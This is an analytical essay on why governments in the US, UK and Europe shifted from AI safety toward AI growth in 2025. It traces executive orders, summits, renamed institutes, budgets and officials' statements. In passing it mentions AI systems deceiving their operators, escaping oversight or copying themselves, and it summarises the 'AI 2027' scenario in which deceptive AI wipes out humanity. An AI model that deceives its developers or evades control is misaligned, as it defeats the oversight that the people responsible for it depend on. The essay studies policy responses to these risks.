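# Why governments turned away from AI safety in 2025: the political and economic causes

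## What governments changed in 2025

In 2025, governments shifted their words, rules and institutions from reducing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) to promoting its growth. The shift was sharpest in the United States, where Donald Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on the day he took office. Britain, France and the European Union moved the same way within weeks. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, also traced the change through NATO and the Munich Security Conference. Leading AI companies had signed a pledge on AI and elections at the 2024 Munich conference, but nobody at the 2025 conference tried to replace it.

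AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse or through operators losing control of them. In American politics, the term often also covers biased outputs and misinformation. AI security is narrower and concerns AI-enabled threats to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The distinction matters most for loss of control, because a model that deceives its operators is a safety problem under any definition but a security problem only if officials classify it as one. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, uses "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attackers, while ministers in 2025 mostly meant protecting the public from attackers who use AI. Most of the disputed policies concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

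### The position at the end of 2023

On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced that twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, had agreed a joint text with the European Union. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. The signatories were concerned about both misuse and failures of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration was not binding, and it also praised the benefits of AI at some length and favored a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. Governments were therefore already emphasizing the opportunities of AI in 2023, but that emphasis became far more dominant in 2025.

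Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden had signed a more forceful measure, *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It directed the Department of Commerce to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to make companies building "dual-use foundation models" report to the government. The order defined these as large models, trained on broad data, that perform well (or would after easy modification) at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws for powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. Until officials settled on a better technical test, the rule covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if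 the training data were mainly biological sequences.

A company above the threshold had to tell the government what it was training or planned to train, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), how it protected them, and what it had found in red-team tests, which are deliberate attacks meant to expose a system's flaws. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and total computing power. A developer whose model did badly in the tests had to report that, but the reporting rules did not stop it from selling the model.

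The reporting rules were a small part of a long order. Safety and security came first among its eight principles, but the others included support for workers and unions, consumer protection, privacy, and "advancing equity and civil rights". A Republican could therefore dislike the order for reasons unrelated to biological weapons.

Both countries also founded testing bodies. According to Kraus, Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had funded with £100 million earlier in 2023. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government listed four subjects for its early tests: uses in weapons and crime, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The institute was not a regulator, and would neither certify models as safe nor decide on their release. The American institute, launched the same month,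 was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. At a second summit, in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies committed to assessing and managing the risks of their models, and that fall the United States announced an international network of safety institutes.

### January to July 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148*, which rescinded 78 earlier orders and memoranda. The AI order is item (ggg) on the list, between one on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions over the West Bank. The stated reasons for the revocations concern diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation. None concerns AI, so one can infer very little from the order alone about what anyone in the new administration thought of AI's risks.

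Trump gave reasons specific to AI three days later, in Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. The word "safe" appears only once in the text, in the title of Biden's revoked order.

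The next summit in the Bletchley series, which its French hosts called the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February. President Emmanuel Macron declared "a time for innovation and acceleration" (Fuelle and Lang, *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy*, 2025), and the American vice president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Macron also promised simpler European rules, and the president of the European Commission announced €50 billion of public money for AI infrastructure. In DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025), Mark Scott concluded that competition had replaced safety as the politicians' main concern.

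Sixty signatories, including China and India, endorsed the closing statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), but the United States and Britain did not. The statement's six priorities range from digital divides to jobs and energy use, and "safe" appears only in a list of adjectives, so the text offers little evidence that the two countries refused because they rejected AI safety. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits in one short paragraph and did not repeat the warning of catastrophic harm, so they too had moved away from the position taken at Bletchley. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Context, a Thomson Reuters Foundation news site, that Britain appeared to be signaling a loss of interest in bias and discrimination, which are separate concerns from catastrophic harm.

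On 14 February Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would gain a team on criminal misuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle said its work otherwise "won't change". In a speech that day, he said Britain would "reject the doomsayers and the pessimists" but could have none of the promised growth without mitigating the risks (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, so loss of control stayed on the renamed institute's agenda.

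The American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February, and Context reported that the government had sidelined the institute. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that officials had long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that did not include loss of control. Its new tasks were to assess rival states' AI systems, including possible hidden backdoors, and to guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

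On 23 July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. It opens with a "race to achieve global dominance" and has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Much of the plan, reproduced in full in Georgetown University's AGORA database (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), is about removing obstacles to AI. Agencies were to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when giving out federal money. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI.

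But the same document also included much that researchers would call AI safety. It acknowledged that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposed a program on interpretability (working out why a model produces what it does), control and robustness, under the Pentagon's research agency with CAISI as a partner. It also called for more testing, including government tests of frontier models for threats to national security. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed these government tests and quoted the plan's warning that the strongest systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". These passages suggest that the White House had not simply decided the technology was harmless.

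### Words, rules, institutions and money

Official language, binding rules, institutions and budgets can each move without the others, and in 2025 they moved by very different amounts.

Governments changed their language more than anything else. Within eight months, they had dropped "safety" from the names of the summit and both institutes, and the G7 leaders had issued a statement on AI that did not use the word. Rachovitsa reports that NIST told scientists who worked with the American institute to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and that the British institute replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" in its public materials.

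Binding rules on AI changed a good deal in Washington, though there were few to begin with. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he ended its instruction to make frontier developers report their training runs and test results. The order had never given the government power to stop a release. Other places had less to undo. Britain had no general AI law and kept delaying one. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI, but the EU's AI Act remained law, and American states kept passing AI laws despite efforts in Congress to block them.

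Both institutes survived, but observers disagreed about how much the American one had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw its "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. Both have a point, since CAISI kept its testing role but Lutnick changed the purpose of the testing. The emphasis on "demonstrable" risks matters because the Bletchley signatories had worried largely about harms that nobody could yet demonstrate. The United States also stayed out of the second and third joint testing exercises of the international network.

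Rachovitsa concludes that both bodies now deal only with security risks. This seems too strong for Britain. The AI Security Institute still lists research on alignment (whether systems behave as intended), on the control of misaligned systems, and on whether models can copy themselves or escape oversight. The government's website now lists the institute under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, so its standing in government has not obviously fallen.

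After almost eight months of operation, the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had hired 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It now has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and access to leading models before their release.

The American figures are far smaller and harder to interpret. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested $831.9 million for the whole of NIST, a cut of about $628 million (NIST, 2025). Congress instead provided $1.847 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes accompanying instructions to provide at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI, with up to $10 million for CAISI. In April 2026 a group of U.S. House members (2026) cited the same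 sums when they asked for full funding in the following year. If Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a vendor's blog post, is right that the center's $10 million matched the two previous years, its funding did not change as the government turned away from AI safety. That would be evidence about Congress more than about the White House, which proposed a cut to NIST as a whole.

NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that the administration proposed raising CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million for fiscal 2027. The stated purpose of the increase was American "technological and marketplace dominance". The same year it made this proposal, the administration also set up a voluntary process for frontier developers to work with the government on security, according to the think tank IAPS.

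### The proposed causes

A good explanation of the turn has to account for why governments almost stopped using the word "safety" while their testers kept their jobs. People have offered seven explanations, which can all be true at once.

Officials may have lowered their estimates of how likely and how severe the harms are, or they may have deprioritized the risks without believing them smaller. Partisan coding, in which people come to see a position as belonging to one party, may have turned AI safety into a Democratic cause that Republicans had reason to drop. Hostility to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, may have extended to AI safety, which the movement did much to fund. Technology investors who backed Trump's campaign or advised his White House may have obtained the light regulation they wanted. Rivalry with China may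 have made any delay look dangerous, or given people who already disliked regulation a respectable argument against it. Governments with weak growth may have been unwilling to risk driving away AI investment. Or the issue may have lost salience, meaning attention from the public, the press and officials, because the catastrophe that people feared in 2023 had not happened.

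## Did officials think the risk was smaller, or give it less weight?

Few of the officials who led the turn away from AI safety said that AI had become less dangerous. Vance talked mostly about the downsides of caution. Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and the White House named several serious dangers in a plan that was otherwise about speeding up AI development. The clearest exception was David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who said in August 2025 that the pessimists had been wrong.

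Whether officials doubted the risk or gave it less weight affects what would change their minds. Those who think a disaster unlikely may respond to evidence that it is likely. That evidence is less informative to an official who already accepts the danger but ranks it below growth or rivalry with China, and who may respond better to a policy that interferes less with those priorities.

### A simple decision model

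Suppose that a government adopts a safety policy when

p × L × e × w > C

Here p is the probability officials assign to a harm, L is the loss if it happens, and e is the share of the risk that the policy would remove. The weight w is how much officials care about this harm compared with others of the same expected size. C is the total downside of the policy in lost growth, lost ground to rivals and political trouble.

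An official's risk estimate combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Officials deprioritize a risk when they give it less weight, or see greater downsides to acting on it, without changing that estimate. When Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", for example, he gave little weight to harms that nobody had yet demonstrated, however probable they might be. Losing confidence in a rule is a separate change, since an official can take a danger seriously and still drop a rule that he expects to fail.

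The numbers in this example are invented. A government is considering compulsory tests of frontier models before their release. Officials put the chance of a major AI disaster in the next decade at 2% and the loss at $1 trillion. They expect the tests to remove a quarter of the risk, and they give this harm the same weight as any other, so w is 1. The tests are therefore worth 0.02 × $1 trillion × 0.25 × 1, or $5 billion. They cost $4 billion, so the government adopts them. The table shows what happens when one thing changes.

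| What changes | Value of the tests | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 billion | $4 billion | Keep |
| Officials halve p, to 1% | $2.5 billion | $4 billion | Drop |
| C doubles | $5 billion | $8 billion | Drop |
| Officials halve w, to 0.5 | $2.5 billion | $4 billion | Drop |

An outsider who sees only that the government dropped the tests cannot tell which of these changes was responsible. By the same formula, the government acts when p is greater than C ÷ (L × e × w), the break-even probability, which starts at 1.6%. Dropping the tests shows only that officials' estimate of p is now below break-even. This happens if they halve their estimate from 2% to 1%. It also happens if their estimate stays at 2% but the cost doubles, because the break-even probability then rises to 3.2%.

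The model is too simple in two ways that matter here. First, it uses a single p for every harm. An official may think mass unemployment unlikely and a devastating cyberattack likely, so each statement about risk has to be matched to the specific harm it describes.

Many officials probably have no estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. For the very worst harms, even a tiny probability would justify a cheap rule. If each of 340 million American lives is worth $10 million, which is roughly what federal agencies assume, human extinction would cost the United States alone $3,400 trillion. A $4 billion rule that removed 1% of the risk would then be worthwhile if the probability of extinction were above about 1 in 8,500. An official who rejected the rule because of its cost would have to think extinction less likely than that, think the rule nearly useless, or discount the harm heavily. It is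 more plausible that most ministers never do this calculation, and that giving a risk less weight may just mean they think about it less often.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Officials' explicit statements about likelihood are the most direct evidence of how large they thought the risk was. An official could say that regulation would be ruinous, or that AI is a great opportunity, whatever probability they gave the risk.

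Continued spending on testing also offers some evidence of how officials judged the risk. Suppose the government in the illustration also has a voluntary testing program that costs $100 million and removes 5% of the risk. The program's break-even probability is 0.2%, so officials who cut their estimate from 2% to 1% would drop the compulsory tests but keep the voluntary ones. They would drop both only if their estimate fell below 0.2%. CAISI's survival on a small budget therefore proves little about what the White House believed. Britain's much larger spending is somewhat stronger evidence of what its officials believed.

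New evidence of danger can also help tell the two explanations apart, but only if it is strong enough to bring everyone to the same estimate. A warning that merely doubled everyone's estimate would lead both groups to restore the compulsory tests. Officials who had halved p would go from 1% to 2%, above their line of 1.6%, and officials facing doubled costs would go from 2% to 4%, above their line of 3.2%. If a dramatic demonstration instead convinced everyone that the probability was 3%, the officials who had halved p would restore the tests, but those facing doubled costs still would not. The nearest real case is Washington's reaction in 2026 to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

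Politicians choose their public words for effect, so their statements about risk may reflect strategy rather than belief. Some statements are still useful evidence, but they deserve different weights. A statement is better evidence of belief when it weakens the speaker's own case, when misleading his audience would hurt him, or when it agrees with what he said before he had the job.

### Expert estimates in early 2025

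The *International AI Safety Report*, which originated at the Bletchley summit, gave officials an outside opinion on the risk in January 2025. About a hundred experts wrote it, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They broadly agreed that existing general-purpose systems were not capable enough to escape human control, but they disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others gave it a modest probability but thought it deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. The news on biological weapons had become more worrying, and the report noted that one leading company had raised its own rating of that risk from low to medium.

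The experts also described an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may spend money on measures that turn out to be unnecessary, but if it waits for proof, it may act too late.

Survey estimates also differed. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecaster with a strong record on other subjects put it at about 0.4%.

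An official could therefore choose a low estimate that some respected experts shared. But an official who lowered their estimate in the fifteen months between the Bletchley and Paris summits was not following the experts. None of this evidence shows that experts became less worried over that period, and they became more worried about biological weapons.

### JD Vance

Vance (2025) said in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. Nearly everything he then said about restricting AI concerned the harm that restrictions would do. He argued that restrictions "now" would favor established companies and paralyze one of the most promising technologies in generations, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off".

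Vance closed with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword the day before. Such weapons, he said, are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty in the right ones. He put AI among the things people might think of as dangerous, and warned that holding back would damage more than GDP or the stock market. Concerns about safety do not all "go out the window," he said, "but focus matters." This comes close to defining deprioritization, because he was saying that governments should now focus on something else, without saying that the concerns were mistaken.

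He was much more definite about jobs. He said AI "will never replace human beings", which is a very confident claim about likelihood. Elsewhere in the speech he said that his administration would "refuse to view AI as a purely disruptive technology", which is more a decision about how to talk about AI than a forecast.

Vance also advised governments to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, since the rules might serve the company and not the public (*Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, 2025). In the model, this is mainly a doubt about e. It could also affect p, because much of the evidence about dangerous capabilities comes from the same companies, but Vance did not make that argument.

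His concession about safety is more believable because he had reasons to play the danger down. He was addressing European governments, and in the same speech he complained that some of them were thinking of tightening their rules on American technology firms. Saying that AI was safe would have helped his case, but he never said so.

Three months later he spoke at greater length to Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist. Douthat's previous guest had been Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI after losing confidence in its commitment to safety. Kokotajlo had since worked on "AI 2027", a set of predictions about the next few years (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse*). In one of its two endings, AI systems that have deceived their developers wipe out humanity.

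Vance had read it. When Douthat (2025) first asked him about jobs in the interview *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, he was again optimistic. He said that forecasters in the 1970s had expected cash machines to put bank tellers out of work, but that there are now more tellers than before. His real worries were about "pretty much everything non-economic". He feared that teenagers would prefer chatbots to people, which he thought could be "profoundly dark and negative". He also feared that "we could wake up very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity", with bank accounts no longer safe and communications satellites under threat.

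"Very soon" is a statement about likelihood, and not a reassuring one. It also did not help the message he had taken to Paris.

Douthat then asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. "I don't know," Vance answered. He said that if the United States paused and the People's Republic of China (PRC) did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". Vance did not dispute that AI could get out of control, but answering a hypothetical question doesn't show that he thought it likely.

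His answer is partly about C, because a pause might let a rival win, and partly about e, because an American pause removes little of the risk if Chinese developers still build the same dangerous system. In the illustration above, cutting e from 25% to 10% reduces the value of the policy from $5 billion to $2 billion, so it is no longer worth adopting, even though nobody's estimate of the danger has changed. "AI 2027" describes the same dilemma, with American decision-makers choosing whether to slow down while China is close behind. So Vance may have taken from it a stronger sense of both the race and the risk.

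The better explanation for Vance is that he gave the risks less weight and doubted that American restraint would work. The exception is unemployment, where he seems to have believed the risk was low. Nothing he said in either place indicates that he had once thought AI was more dangerous.

### David Sacks

Sacks disputed how likely the danger was. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote on X on 9 August 2025, in a post that *David Sacks on the current state of AI* (2025) reproduces in full. "Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. He said doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. In that scenario, the leading model would improve itself, leave its competitors behind and quickly become a superintelligence.

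Sacks thought that the leading models performed about equally well, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were becoming more specialized. He wrote that models were also "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, so people had to prompt them repeatedly and check the results.

These observations are fairly weak evidence against one route to disaster, in which a single company's model gets far ahead of the rest. Close competition in August 2025 is quite compatible with a take-off that begins in 2027, the year in Kokotajlo's title. The observations have almost no bearing on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Close competition might make that danger worse, since more companies would have a model that could do it. Sacks also welcomed "a major role for open source", meaning models that anyone can download and modify. Their developers cannot take them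 back if they prove dangerous.

He offered no guarantee that capabilities would stay so evenly spread, writing that "this could change." He thought the most likely bad outcome was "a marriage of corporate and state power", in which governments used companies' trust-and-safety teams for censorship. He gave a high probability to this danger, which the Bletchley Declaration hardly mentions, and a low one to loss of control, which had worried its signatories.

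Some evidence suggests that his view had changed. When Trump chose him, Fortune (2024) reported that Sacks had apparently deleted some old posts about OpenAI. In them he had found "something unsettling" in the company's mission to create AGI, and had called its possible success "a reason for concern". By August 2025 he was calling AGI overhyped. The two positions are compatible, because the earlier one is about what would happen if a company built AGI and the later one is about whether any company soon will. If p is the chance of AGI multiplied by the chance of disaster given AGI, Sacks seems to have lowered his estimate of the first and said little about the second. The deletions are weak evidence that he changed his mind, since he may have just been tidying up before taking office.

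Sacks also thought that restraint would do enormous harm. Fortune (2025) reported that at the launch of the Action Plan in July, he called the consequences of losing the AI race "unthinkable". He was still making the argument the following January, when he blamed pessimism for putting the country's lead in danger (Bove, 2026). His low p or his high C alone would have been enough to turn him against regulation. Someone who thinks restraint is so harmful has a motive to believe, or at least to say, that the danger is small, and Sacks's background as an investor gives him another.

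In October 2025 David Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was frightening officials into adopting rules that would suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this a convenient line for accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. It is reasonable to suspect the motives of both sides, since an AI company can profit from alarm and an investor like Sacks from calm, but those motives don't show how dangerous AI is.

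Sacks probably believed what he wrote in August. He named particular predictions, gave reasons that readers could check, and added a qualification that a pure advocate would have left out. He is the best example of an official who thought the risk was low, at least the risk of a takeover by a single superintelligent system. It is harder to say whether that belief shaped his policy or was just convenient for it.

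### The White House's Action Plan

Seventeen days before that post, Sacks had signed the introduction to the Action Plan with Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. The introduction was more cautious than the post. In it, the White House promised to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI" and said this would require "constant vigilance".

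Some of the plan's passages on risk are weaker evidence than others of what officials believed, because the White House had other reasons to want the measures they propose. For example, the plan admits that frontier systems are "poorly understood" and explains that developers often cannot tell why a model produced a particular output. This makes the model's behavior hard to predict, and so makes it hard to use AI in defense "or other applications where lives are at stake". The proposed research on interpretability and control would let the armed forces use AI more, so an official would favor it even if he thought the chance of catastrophe was tiny. The passage therefore shows that the White House knew about a technical problem that worries safety researchers, but not that it shared their worry.

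The tests of frontier models also had two purposes, to guard against dangers from American products and to learn about China. The White House wanted CAISI to look for risks from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. One reason it gave was that dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. CAISI would run the tests "in partnership with" developers, so they would delay only developers that agreed to them. Still, the plan also recommended recruiting leading researchers to look for these dangers, and officials who expected none would have had little reason to do that.

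The White House was willing to impose a burden for the sake of biosecurity. It warned that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens". Laboratories use synthetic DNA and RNA in ordinary research, but the same material could be used to make a weapon. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen the sequences customers order and check who the customers are, and the White House wanted to enforce this "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". This is the best evidence in the plan that officials took a catastrophic risk seriously. However, the burden fell on laboratories and their suppliers, not on AI developers. The White House could accept a high probability for engineered pathogens and still refuse to slow the companies building the models.

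The plan has much less on the harms that Sacks dismissed. *'AI Action Plan' Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), a commentary in *Insurance Journal*, complained that the plan covered other subjects at length but left out all three, although they would make AI systems even harder to understand. The omission is equally consistent with a belief that such systems are far off and with a wish to avoid a subject that would complicate a plan about winning a race.

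The White House justified its opposition to regulation on grounds of timing, saying that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Vance had likewise objected in Paris to restricting AI "now". Waiting is one side of the evidence dilemma that Bengio's group described. A government can wait even if it doesn't think the risk is small, provided it expects clear warning before any disaster and enough time to respond. The White House did not explain in the plan why it expected either.

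Kratsios was blunter in a United Nations debate about military AI in September 2025. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, he rejected any kind of international oversight, while many other speakers, including David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, wanted formal controls. Kratsios was objecting to who would make the rules, so we can't infer from his objection how dangerous he thought the weapons were.

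The White House as a whole is therefore a mixed case. Its officials still thought the risk from weapons and cyberattacks was substantial, and they chose measures that would not slow AI companies. The plan contains too little about loss of control to show whether the other signatories agreed with Sacks.

### British ministers

There is no sign that the British government's estimate of the risk fell. Even at the height of official concern, when it founded its institute in November 2023, the government described a complete loss of human control over AI as the "most unlikely but extreme risk" that the institute would study (quoted in eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*). Fifteen months later, in the Munich speech in which he rejected the "doomsayers", Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI, and of AGI in particular, "would be catastrophic", and he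 did not call it unlikely. He said that "we don't yet know the full extent" of the risks from models themselves, and he cited the *International AI Safety Report* on the possibility of losing control.

He also reported that the institute had found a clear upward trend over 18 months in the capabilities that matter most for national security. Models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. Testers had got around the safeguards of every model they tried. Kyle thought it "almost certain" that these capabilities would keep improving. Taken at face value, all of this would raise p.

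Ten days after the speech, Kyle repeated its main points in a written statement to Parliament, available on Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records. "We cannot afford to ignore them," he wrote of the risks from models themselves. The statement is better evidence of his views than the speech, because an audience at a security conference expects to hear about threats. British ministers who knowingly mislead Parliament are expected to resign, so he had good reason not to invent a worry there. The government also kept paying for a large team to study these risks, which suggests that its concern was sincere.

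Kyle gave one reason for changing the institute's name when he said that the changes would help "to unleash AI and grow the economy" (Fortune, 2025). Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted that its focus had been on security "from the start". That was true of much of its work, but not of its early tests for bias.

Kyle's account of the institute's tests best shows how he weighed the risk. He said loss of control "must be avoided at all costs", but a few sentences later he promised that the tests would be neither a barrier to market access nor a "blocker to innovation". He was prepared to spend public money on understanding the danger, but he ruled out using the tests to keep a dangerous model off the market.

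## The turn to competitiveness under Biden

Before Trump returned to office, American Democrats faced the same choice between safety and growth as Kyle, and some chose much as he did. In 2024, senators from both parties called for tens of billions of dollars a year for AI, California's Democratic governor vetoed the country's most ambitious AI safety bill, and Biden told his agencies that the United States risked losing its lead. If the turn began before Trump's election, the election explains less of it.

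The 2024 record partly supports this claim. Democrats were promoting AI much harder by the end of Biden's term, and several used arguments that Vance and Lutnick would later repeat. Meanwhile, though, Biden's officials kept expanding the government's testing work.

### Congress

In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, two Democrats and two Republicans, published a roadmap for AI legislation. Its most prominent recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defense. The figure came from a national commission, which had estimated federal spending at about $1 billion in 2020 and proposed doubling it every year for five years. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) reported that spending had reached only about $3 billion by fiscal 2023. Caps on the federal budget made a large increase unlikely, so Chuck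 Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, wanted to use emergency funding. He expected to need a similar amount for defense.

The senators still addressed safety. They asked for money for the AI Safety Institute, urged companies not to release systems that fell short of industry standards, and told committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release. They also wanted committees to "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", which is close to asking for the risk estimate that most officials lacked.

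However, the senators specified an amount for research spending and left almost all decisions about safety to others. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* found "minimal calls for explicit guardrails" in the senators' roadmap. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, feared that committees would take too long for any law to come in time. Congress ultimately passed very little AI legislation of any kind.

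A House task force on AI, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, published its report in December 2024, six weeks after the election. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) described the 273-page report as focused on the global race for leadership in AI. According to Axios' *House unveils bipartisan AI report* (2024), the members favored governing according to risk and changing policy in small steps as the technology advanced, and mostly offered broad principles instead of specific rules. Fox News' *Government officials weigh benefits and risks of artificial intelligence* quoted a group that welcomed the report but thought it put too little emphasis on "catastrophic risks".

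Both parties' leaders in the House praised the report. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, stressed the benefits of AI, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, asked for "appropriate guardrails" against bad actors (Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024)). The report is better evidence about Congress than about Biden, since Republicans controlled the House and chaired the task force. It also gave testing some help, as MeriTalk reports that Obernolte's later attempt to write CAISI into law built on the task force's recommendations.

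Congress had meanwhile given the AI Safety Institute very little money. In 2024 Schumer announced up to $10 million to set it up (Goldman 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). That is about one three-thousandth of the yearly research spending that Schumer's group wanted, and less than a tenth of the £100 million that Britain had given its taskforce the year before. Goldman also cites a *Washington Post* investigation which found that NIST, the institute's parent agency, was short of staff in key technology areas and that many of its buildings were below acceptable standards.

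The American institute had a small budget from the start, so a small budget cannot be a sign of the 2025 turn. The Bletchley Declaration and Biden's executive order may make AI safety seem a higher priority for Washington as a whole in 2023 and 2024 than it was.

### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. They would have had to submit safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off the models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable for certain harms (Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024)). Bengio and three other professors, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out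 that it required no license (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*).

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto California's AI safety bill, which Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* described as a rare move. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi separately called the bill "more harmful than helpful" (Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024)).

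Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, wrote in a second letter that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge", so the tests and standards that companies would need to comply barely existed (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They doubted that the bill would stop anyone from making a biological or chemical weapon, because a Californian could download an open model released in another state. They preferred federal controls on the physical materials, much as the White House later did in its Action Plan.

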